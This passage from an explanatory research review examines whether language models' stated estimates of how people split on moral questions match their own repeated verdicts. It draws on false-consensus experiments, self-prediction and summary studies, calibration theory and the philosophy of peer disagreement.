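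Measured in percentage points, the model's estimates depended less on its own choice than people's did on theirs. The paper's standardized effect size is larger for the model (1.27, compared with 0.95 for people) because it divides the difference by the standard deviation of the estimates, and the model's estimates varied less than half as much as people's.

The dependence may not come from anything like an opinion, because later answers in a reply depend on earlier ones. In another survey from the same study, text-davinci-003 called itself strongly conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, but strongly liberal in 99.3 percent when the researchers reversed the order of the options. After the reversal, its later answers about morality also moved somewhat toward those of real liberals.

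Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave all four stories from 1977 to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played 40 invented Korean and American students, both men and women. When the models could choose freely, their choices were too one-sided to compare. GPT-4 made the same choice for all 40 students in three of the stories.

The researchers therefore wrote a choice into the prompt as if the model had already made it, then asked the model what percentage of the general public would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate for the first option was when the prompt gave that option, rather than the second, as the model's choice.

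| Story | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Sign the supermarket's release or refuse | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay the traffic fine or contest it | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against a space program | about 9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The figure of 9 for the space program differs from the 17.2 that Choi and colleagues list. Their two estimates for that story, 65.7 and 48.5 percent, are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the averages that Park and colleagues give for all four stories. If those averages weight the stories equally, the results for the other three stories imply that the space program estimates were about 48 and 39 percent, a difference of about 9. With that figure, GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed about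 twice the human effect on this story, though all four models showed a smaller average effect than people across the four stories.

Twelve of the 16 differences are statistically significant, but these include Llama 2's difference of a single point. The larger differences vary so much between stories that it's hard to say that any of these models generally projects its choice.

The main test also can't show whether a model's own view affects its estimate, because the researchers assigned the model its choice. They report in a footnote that the effect also appeared when models chose freely, in cases where a model's choices varied enough to check.

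A second experiment suggests the estimates change with whatever the prompt contains. When the researchers added an argument against the assigned choice in the supermarket story, the difference reversed in all four models. It went from 25.5 to −29.5 for Claude and from 40.5 to −33.0 for Mixtral. Adding reasoning about something unrelated raised the difference for Llama 2 from 1.0 to 37.0.

Asking a model to reason before estimating had mixed results. It reduced GPT-4's difference on the space program from 20.0 to 0.3. But when GPT-4 also had to reconsider its reasoning, its difference on the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 24.5.

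Developers have since replaced all five models in these two studies, and newer ones may behave differently. Liu and colleagues found that a model's stated percentages and its own answers had different top answers on more than a third of survey questions, so the percentages aren't just copies of the model's own answers, though they could still be skewed toward them. Asking for the percentage in a new conversation at least keeps any earlier verdict out of the text the model reads.

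### When one's own answer is evidence about others

Some false consensus is reasonable. If someone knows little about what other people think, her own answer is a sample of one, and she should use it. Suppose that her other information is worth as much as hearing $n$ people's answers, a share $m$ of which were yes. If she counts her own answer like anyone else's, her estimate of the share who would say yes is

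$$\frac{nm+x}{n+1}$$

where $x$ is 1 if her own answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Two people with the same information and opposite answers will then differ by $1/(n+1)$.

Someone who considers every possible share equally likely has $n=2$ and $m=0.5$, so she should estimate 67 percent if her own answer is yes and 33 percent if it is no. The 17-point difference from 1977 corresponds to an $n$ of about 5, which isn't obviously irrational for an unfamiliar situation. After a poll of 1,000 people, the difference should be about a tenth of a point.

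The error is to give one's own answer more weight than another person's. If a woman has heard from 20 neighbors and her estimate still changes by 17 percentage points depending on her own answer, she is counting herself as about four people.

A model has less reason than a person to use its own answer this way. It isn't a member of the population, and its training text already contains many people's opinions, so $n$ should be large on a familiar topic. Its answer also comes from that text, so adding the answer to the estimate counts some of the evidence twice.

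Repeating the question makes the mistake worse. If one model gives the same verdict forty times, someone who started with no idea what share of people agree, and who wrongly counted each verdict as a different person's answer, would estimate that 41/42 of people agree, or about 98 percent.

If a model's verdict usually matches the majority's, it can still be useful evidence of which side is probably larger on an unfamiliar question, but not of how much larger.

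In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the assigned choice was at most evidence about one fictional student. Mixtral's difference of 40.5 points is more than the 33 points we'd expect from someone who knew nothing else about people. Llama 2's difference of 37 points after unrelated reasoning is just as hard to justify.

### Predicting the probabilities a model will state

*Me, Myself, and π* tests whether a model can report the distribution of its own answers, using 196 ethical dilemmas that each offer a choice between two actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas by combining six moral conflicts, such as loyalty versus truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. The researchers kept those on which three models gave clearly different probabilities.

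A model first reasons through a dilemma step by step and gives its probability of taking each action. The average over 10 runs is the target for its predictions. In separate calls, without reasoning, the model predicts the probabilities its "future self" will give. For comparison, it also gives its probabilities directly, with no mention of a future self.

The researchers compare the target $p$ with each alternative $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

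$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the target than its direct answers were.

The target is made of probabilities the model states. If a model wrote 70/30 after every round of reasoning, the target would be 70/30, even if the model would pick the first action every time it had to choose. Predicting the target accurately therefore doesn't show that a model can predict how often it would choose each action when sampled.

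GPT-5.2 could also predict the target without introspection, meaning access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. It might have learned from ordinary text that people become less certain when they think through both sides of a dilemma. It could then predict more moderate probabilities for anyone.

The researchers had models predict each other as well as themselves. Across the dilemmas and three other tasks, such as predicting a particular word of a coming reply, the models predicted themselves better on average ($p=0.021$). The paper's average scores suggest that this advantage varied by task. On the dilemmas, self-prediction scored 68.7 percent, while the mean of the ten models' averages was 62.4 percent. When models had to recognize which prompt had produced a text, self-prediction scored 39.1 percent and the mean was 43.4 percent.

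False consensus could produce the advantage on the dilemmas. A model with no access to its own workings might predict that everyone, itself included, will answer roughly as it would answer now. This prediction will usually be more accurate for the model itself than for a model that disagrees with it. The researchers chose the dilemmas because models disagreed about them, which would increase the difference.

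GPT-5.2's result is some evidence against this explanation, because its predictions were closer to the target than its direct answers were. A stronger test would check whether, on the same dilemmas, its predictions beat both its direct answers and the best predictions by other models. Even then, two outputs from the same network can share a tendency, such as often writing 0.65, that other models don't have.

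The paper also looks for a mechanism inside Qwen3-32B by examining attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When the prompt asked the model for a prediction about its future self, attention in one layer was spread over more of the text. Copying this pattern into the direct-question run reproduced 23.9 percent of the change in the model's preference between the two actions. But the prediction prompt is longer, which gives attention more tokens to spread over, so the pattern may have little to do with introspection.

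### Summarizing a model's own answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, test a model's self-knowledge against the answers it actually gives. Their questions are factual, not moral. A model asked for the main city of France might answer Paris on most calls and Marseille or Toulouse on a few. A good summary of these answers would name all three cities and indicate how likely each is.

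To score a summary $s$, the researchers collect 50 answers, $a$, from the model. They take a further answer, hide one word, and have a second model guess the word. The second model guesses once with the 50 answers in its prompt and once with the summary instead. If the summary contains the same information, the two guesses should have the same probabilities. The score is the average Wasserstein distance between them,

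$$\mathbb{E}\left[W\big(p(b_i\mid s,b_{-i}),\;p(b_i\mid a,b_{-i})\big)\right]$$

where $b_i$ is the hidden word and $b_{-i}$ is the rest of the answer. Lower scores are better.

The score detects missing answers more reliably than missing proportions. On 95 percent of questions, a summary with hedged likelihoods scored better than one that gave only the most common answer. It scored better than a plain list of the possible answers on 74 percent.

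The table shows scores in thousandths for five of the 16 chat models, averaged over three sets of 1,000 questions. "Single answer" is the model's reply at temperature 0, with no attempt at a summary.

| Model | Questions with one answer on every call | Single answer | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
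| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For 11 of the 16 models, a summary described the model's answers less well than a single answer did, and for the other five the two did about equally well. Having the model reason first usually made its summary worse. Four models trained for reasoning also scored worse with a summary than with a single answer. The later version of the paper, *SelfReflect* (2026), adds that fine-tuning models for the task doesn't solve the problem.

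The differences look small, but even good summaries score close to 90. Summaries that people wrote of samples of Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90 on one set of questions, and the model's own summaries of its samples scored 88.

The single answer is hard to beat because it is a perfect summary whenever a model always gives the same answer. In one analysis, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample on 54 percent of the questions. On two thirds of those questions, its summary after reasoning still offered several possible answers.

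The summaries seem to list answers that are plausible in general, including some the model would hardly ever give. The wording may have encouraged this, because Kirchhof and colleagues describe the basic prompt as asking for all possible answers, which differs from asking what the model would say on repeated calls. The extra answers can still help a user. Summaries after reasoning contained the correct answer on 74.1 percent of questions, compared with 71.3 percent for single answers.

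Giving a model 20 of its own answers and asking for a summary worked better for every model except the smallest, whose score didn't change. But this isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because another model could summarize the same 20 answers just as well.

The two papers' conclusions about self-knowledge conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different tasks. GPT-5.2 predicted a number that it would later write about two given actions, while the models in the other study had to describe how often they would give each answer to an open-ended question. Predicting how many of forty moral verdicts will be yes is like the first task in having two given options and like the second in counting answers, so we can't infer from either result how well a model would do it.

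## What the gap says about knowing of disagreement and being undecided

Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of people would call an act wrong, but calls the act wrong in all forty of its own answers. Whether this shows that the model has information about human disagreement but isn't undecided itself depends on what it was asked to give in those forty answers, and experiments so far have used four different requests.

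| What the repeated prompt asked for | What the other prompt asked for | Examples | What a gap can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | The share of people who would give each answer | The economic games in *BehaviorBench*; the survey questions of Kambhatla and colleagues with no group named | The model's answers vary less than it estimates people's answers do |
| The answer of a described person | The group's percentages | The Pew questions of Jang and colleagues | The simulated people vary less than the model estimates real people do |
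| The label most annotators would choose | The share of annotators who would choose it | The hate-speech and emotion tests of Ni and colleagues | Very little, because both answers can be correct |
| A draw from odds stated in the prompt | The odds themselves | The 70/30 tests of Jang and colleagues | The model can't sample reliably by simply answering |

Only the model's own answers bear on its own view, and there a gap from the human split isn't in itself an error.

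Whether the gap is a fault depends on what a developer wants from the model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, separates three aims. A model could cover the range of views that people hold, answer faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies, or give answers in the same proportions as a population does. A model that gives the same verdict forty times on a divided question fails the third aim, but it could still meet the first if each reply explained why many people would judge the case differently.

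Matching the proportions can also inform people poorly. If a developer raised the temperature until the verdicts split 55/45, each user would still get only one verdict, and which one they got would depend on chance, not on their case. Wu and Bodhwani add that varied output may reflect either real disagreement among people or uncertainty with no human basis, so variety alone doesn't show that a model represents anyone.

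### Confidence or human variation

Baan and colleagues give exact definitions of the two ways to read the probability $f(k;x)$ that a classifier gives to a label $k$ for a text $x$. If the probability expresses *model confidence*, then among all the texts where the top label gets probability $q$, that label should be correct for a share $q$ of them:

$$\Pr(\text{top label is correct}\mid \text{top probability}=q)=q$$

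If it expresses *human label variation*, it should match people's choices on every single text:

$$\Pr(\text{a person chooses } k\mid x)=f(k;x)$$

Calibration, the usual check on confidence, needs only one trusted label per text. Checking whether a model's probabilities match human variation requires labels from many people for each text, because here a probability of 0.9 means that about 90 of 100 people would choose that label for that text.

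Researchers often conflate knowing that people disagree with being undecided. Baan and colleagues quote a common explanation of calibration, in which an event with a stated probability of 70 percent should occur 70 percent of the time. The "event" could be a person choosing the label or the classifier getting the label right.

A single distribution can't reliably represent both disagreement among people and a model's own indecision. If a classifier has learned exactly how people react to a certain kind of joke, and half of them find it offensive, it should output 50/50. A classifier that can't interpret a joke in an unfamiliar dialect might also output 50/50. More training data could reduce the uncertainty about the dialect, which statisticians call *epistemic*, but not the split over the familiar joke, which is *aleatoric*, meaning that it is inherent in the data.

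The usual training method fits a classifier to the labels in a dataset but doesn't train it to represent how likely it is to be wrong. At best, the classifier learns how people's labels vary, but most datasets have only one label per text. Baan and colleagues would therefore use the classifier's probabilities to represent human variation and estimate the chance of error separately, for example by training another component to predict mistakes.

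A researcher can at least ask a language model the two questions separately: what share of people would call an act wrong and, in another conversation, how confident the model is that it's wrong. Pavlovic and Poesio didn't clearly ask either question in their direct prompt for offensive texts.

On moral questions, the confidence reading also needs an agreed standard of correctness. Some annotation projects supply one by telling everyone to apply the same prescribed standard, while others invite people to express their own beliefs, a distinction Baan and colleagues cite. Under a prescribed standard, an answer is correct if it follows the guidelines, so a model's confidence can be compared with its accuracy. No such guidelines exist for whether a woman should tell her best friend about an affair.

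### Wide and narrow splits

The stated split and the model's own verdicts can each be wide or narrow, and all four combinations make sense. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| | Nearly identical verdicts | Divided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide stated split** | Keeping quiet about a best friend's husband's affair: the model states 60/40 and answers "wrong" 40 times out of 40 | Breaking a promise to a parent who has since died: the model states 50/50 and answers "wrong" 22 times out of 40 |
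| **Narrow stated split** | Setting fire to a neighbour's car for fun: the model states 99/1 and answers "wrong" 40 times out of 40 | Swatting a fly: the model states that 95 percent see nothing wrong with it, but answers "wrong" 15 times out of 40 |

Swatting a fly is the clearest case where someone can be undecided without knowing of any disagreement. A person who has just read about pain in insects may be unsure whether swatting flies is wrong, yet certain that almost nobody else worries about it. A model's divided verdicts could come from the same kind of indecision or from an ambiguity in the word "wrong".

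The results for the broken promise are weaker evidence than they seem that the model's own indecision mirrors the public's, because a model that answered as a different random person on each call would produce the same numbers.

The burning car question has no gap to explain, and its forty verdicts don't show whether collapse would have hidden some doubt. Two narrow distributions can also be concentrated on opposite answers. A model could correctly state that 95 percent of Pakistanis call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, yet answer on all forty calls that it is acceptable. The distance between the two would be 0.95, far larger than on the question about the affair, although neither answer is necessarily a mistake.

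A wide stated split beside identical verdicts is the combination that the experiments produce most often, and it is the hardest to interpret.

### One case, three readings

Suppose people split 55/45 on whether the woman was wrong to keep quiet. Asked how people split, the model states 60/40. Asked for its own verdict 40 times, it answers "wrong" every time. Its stated percentages are 0.05 from the human split, and its verdicts are 0.45 away.

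Let's assume that the model's estimates also rise and fall with the human split across many questions, so 60/40 isn't just a fixed guess. The open question is then what the forty verdicts show about its own view, where a "view" means only a stable tendency to judge a case one way because of the facts of the case. Three readings fit:

- **Firm view.** The facts of the case clearly favour "wrong" in the model's judgement, and it separately estimates that many people would disagree.
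- **Slight lean.** The considerations nearly balance, but the model turns a slight preference into the same verdict every time.
- **Habit.** Some feature of the prompt, such as the position of an option or the mention of a secret, triggers the verdict, and the model has no settled view of the case.

Collapse is one way for a slight lean to produce identical verdicts, but a forced choice could do it too. Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure that the woman did wrong, and that there is a correct answer. If he always answers "wrong", he has a 60 percent chance of being right each time. If he instead answers "wrong" on 60 percent of occasions at random, his chance falls to

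$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

A judge who leans even slightly toward one side does best by choosing that side every time. It would therefore be reasonable for a model with a slight lean to give forty identical verdicts if the prompt asks for a verdict and offers no way to express doubt.

Repeating the prompt can't separate a firm view from a slight lean, and a simple model of the scores shows why. Let $d$ be the amount by which the score for "wrong" exceeds the score for "not wrong". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "wrong" with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so forty identical answers suggest that $d$ is at least about 2.5. Now suppose that each rewording shifts $d$ by a random amount, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $s$. The share of wordings for which "not wrong" becomes the likelier answer is

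$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a $d$ of 6.5, the gap that Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o between two letters when the prompt favoured neither. A model with that gap gives forty identical answers about 94 percent of the time. If $s$ is 2, the favoured verdict changes on fewer than one wording in a thousand. If $s$ is 6, it changes on about one in seven. The forty calls give no information about $s$, so they can't distinguish these two models.

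### What would tell the readings apart

Other tests could help. The table gives what each reading predicts. These predictions follow from the definitions of the readings and aren't experimental results.

| Test | Firm view | Slight lean | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question but keep the facts | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes on some wordings | The verdict stays the same until the triggering feature disappears |
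| Reverse the order of the options | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change | The verdict changes if position is the trigger, and otherwise stays the same |
| Ask for the model's own credence | High, perhaps 90 percent | Perhaps 55 to 65 percent | No particular value |
| Offer an undecided option | The model rarely takes it | The model often takes it | The model ignores it, or always takes it if hedging is the habit |

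The predictions for a slight lean and a habit overlap when the researcher reverses the options. A model with a slight lean may switch because the order matters more than its preference, and a model with a habit of choosing the first option will switch because it has no preference. The option probabilities can separate the two effects. Let $g_1$ be the logarithm of the odds for "wrong" when "wrong" comes first, and $g_2$ the same quantity when it comes second. If position adds a fixed bonus $b$ to whichever option comes first, then

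$$d=\frac{g_1+g_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{g_1-g_2}{2}$$

Suppose $g_1$ is 8 and $g_2$ is −4. The bonus for coming first is 6, and the preference for "wrong" is only 2, which corresponds to 88 percent. A researcher who only sampled answers would see "wrong" on nearly every call in one order and on about 2 percent of calls in the other. The pooled rate would be 51 percent, so the model would look evenly undecided even though it has a moderate preference for "wrong" and a strong tendency to choose the first option.

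Rewording the question can reveal a model's tendency to say yes. The researcher asks "Is this wrong?" in some calls and "Is this acceptable?" in others. If the model answers yes every time, its eighty replies are all the same, but they give no coherent verdict because yes to one question contradicts yes to the other.

A habit that depends on the content of a story is much harder to tell from a firm view. If a model condemns anyone who keeps a secret, its verdict will stay the same when the wording changes or the order is reversed, and it won't choose an undecided option. To distinguish the habit from a view, the researcher has to change a fact that matters. If the friend had once asked never to hear about such things, the woman's silence is easier to defend, and a judge who weighed the facts would at least find the case closer. A model that reacts only to secrecy would condemn her just as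 readily. But a habit with enough exceptions of this kind would respond to every consideration a thoughtful person would raise, and it's not clear what would still distinguish it from a view.

Asking for the model's own credence is the most direct of the tests, but the model may repeat its estimate of other people. If it gives 60 percent for the public and 60 percent for itself, the second figure could reflect a slight lean or just repeat the first. Questions on which the model gives what it estimates to be the minority answer are more useful. Suppose it answers "wrong" on every call, estimates that 30 percent of people would agree, and puts its own credence in "wrong" at 30 percent. That credence contradicts its answers, most likely because the model reported the public's opinion twice. As with estimates of other people, researchers should ask for the credence in a new conversation.

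Selecting an undecided option is stronger evidence than not selecting it, because a model that doesn't select it may only have a tendency to pick a side, as may have happened in the kidney study. If a model selects the option on close cases but not on easy ones, it is probably responding to something about the cases.

The tests can also give conflicting results. A model might give the same verdict under every rewording, yet report a credence of 60 percent and choose the undecided option half the time. That would fit a judge who leans slightly toward the same side however the story is worded, and who always picks the likelier side when he has to choose.

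### Should knowing of disagreement make anyone less sure?

On the firm reading, the model resembles a person who knows that four in ten people disagree with her and is sure of her verdict anyway. Some philosophers think she is making a mistake. The dispute is about *epistemic peers*. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) counts someone as your peer on a question if you think that, if you disagreed about it, each of you would be equally likely to be mistaken.

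Elga defends the *equal weight view*, a form of the conciliatory position. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given to being right before you thought the question through, taking into account what you have since learned about the circumstances. If the other person is a peer, that probability is 50 percent.

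Elga's argument uses a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider equally good at judging finishes, disagree about which horse won. Suppose you are entitled to be 70 percent confident that you saw it correctly because the judgement is yours. The same would then hold for every later disagreement. After 100 of them, without learning any official result, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that you are the better judge. But you would only have compared your friend's answers with your own, and that comparison can't be evidence that hers are worse. Elga adds that it isn't evidence even if you did judge the races better.

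Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become less confident and give the two answers roughly equal credence. His rule is that each friend should explain the disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so the one who got $43 can't argue that the other made a mistake because the answer is $43.

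The rule still lets you give some disagreements little weight. If the friend's answer is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can stay confident that she is wrong. You have checked your answer against common sense, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't. This reason is based on how the two of you reached your answers, and it would apply no matter who had made the calculation.

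The best objection to the conciliatory view is that it discards the original evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly imagines two peers with the same evidence for a hypothesis. One has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. If both must move to 0.5, the person who read the evidence correctly has to revise as much as the person who misread it. The credence they should now have depends on their earlier credences and not on the evidence.

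His second example is worse for the equal weight view. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. If equal weight were the right policy, 0.8 would now be a reasonable credence for them, although neither had a good reason for a high credence before and neither has learned anything new about the subject itself.

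Another problem for the conciliatory view is that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does seems to have to become less confident in it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that the view has received largely negative attention since the early debate.

Kelly's own position is *steadfast* in that a person doesn't always have to split the difference with a peer. Under what he calls the Total Evidence View, a person should weigh both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who judged the original evidence well may have to move a little, but not as far as someone who judged it badly. So a person with good reasons for calling the woman's silence wrong can stay fairly confident after hearing that 45 percent of people disagree.

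Kelly also thinks that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one reasonable credence. If 0.7 and a slightly lower figure are both reasonable, two people who hold them have no obvious reason to change when they meet. Christensen objects with the example of two doctors who know the same facts about a patient. One gives 65 percent to a diagnosis that requires an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35 percent. It would be strange for the first doctor to grant that his colleague's figure is equally well supported and still order the treatment because his own figure happens to be 65. The example has less force against very small differences like those in Kelly's case.

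The most serious difficulty for the steadfast view is that a person who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as one who has read it correctly. Advice to hold firm if you judged well is hard to follow, because both sides will think it applies to them. In Elga's horse race example, a person who favours her own judgements gradually comes to believe, without good reason, that she is a better judge than her peers.

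The two objections partly address different questions. Kelly asks what the evidence supports, while Elga and Christensen ask how someone who must rely on her own judgement should respond to that evidence. The conciliatory answer seems right for horse races and restaurant bills, where people can have track records. On moral questions nobody has an agreed track record, so the hard part is deciding who counts as a peer.

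### How far a split should move a conciliatory judge

If every thoughtful opponent were a peer, the equal weight view would require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness, and he answers it with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and what role rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be mistaken about it, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway towards Beth's position.

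One could object that Ann is relying on her own opinions about souls and rights, and should treat the whole cluster of issues as one large disagreement. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside that much of her outlook, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she considers Beth. His view therefore doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement, but it also gives her no guidance on the disagreement that matters most to her.

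The defence works less well for the woman's silence, because people who agree about honesty, friendship and marriage can still disagree about what she should have done. They have good reason to regard each other as peers on this question, and Elga accepts that his view then requires much more deference than most people show.

Even so, conciliation doesn't mean adopting the public's percentage as one's own credence. Elga compares large groups of peers to Condorcet's result about majorities, in which many independent judges are together more reliable than any one of them. Suppose each of 100 people is right with probability $r$, independently of the others, and someone with no prior opinion learns that 55 say "wrong" and 45 say "not wrong". The odds in favour of "wrong" are

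$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{55-45}$$

If $r$ is 0.6, the odds are about 58 to 1, or 98 percent. A nearly even split can thus support near-certainty.

The result depends heavily on people forming their opinions independently. If they influence one another so much that the 100 opinions provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, divided 11 to 9, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. The result also depends on $r$, and nobody knows what $r$ is for a moral question. If it is 0.5, the split is no evidence. The calculation also supports only the majority, so a judge who accepted these assumptions and had sided with the 45 would have to change her verdict.

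### Why the combination is coherent

"It was wrong to keep quiet" and "60 percent of people would call it wrong" are different claims. The laws of probability allow any combination of credences in the two, so a model could assign 95 percent to the first and 100 percent to the second without inconsistency.

Neither Kelly's view nor Elga's makes it a contradiction in itself for a model to give a firm verdict while estimating that opinion is widely spread. The verdict and the estimate conflict only with a further premise, such as that the people who disagree are as likely to be right as the model is. Even then, Kelly would allow some confidence. Elga would not if a single peer disagreed, but he thinks people often have grounds to reject the premise. With many independent peers, the majority's verdict can deserve more confidence than its share of the vote.

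Researchers could check the premise by describing a person with a similar moral outlook to the model in a separate conversation and asking which of the two would more likely be right if they disagreed about a dilemma of this kind. A model would violate the equal weight view if it answered "equally likely" but still put its credence at 95 percent after being told that the person disagrees.

The forty verdicts can't provide that check. A judge whose confidence in "wrong" fell from 95 to 55 percent when she learned how many people disagree would still answer "wrong" every time if she could only answer "wrong" or "not wrong".
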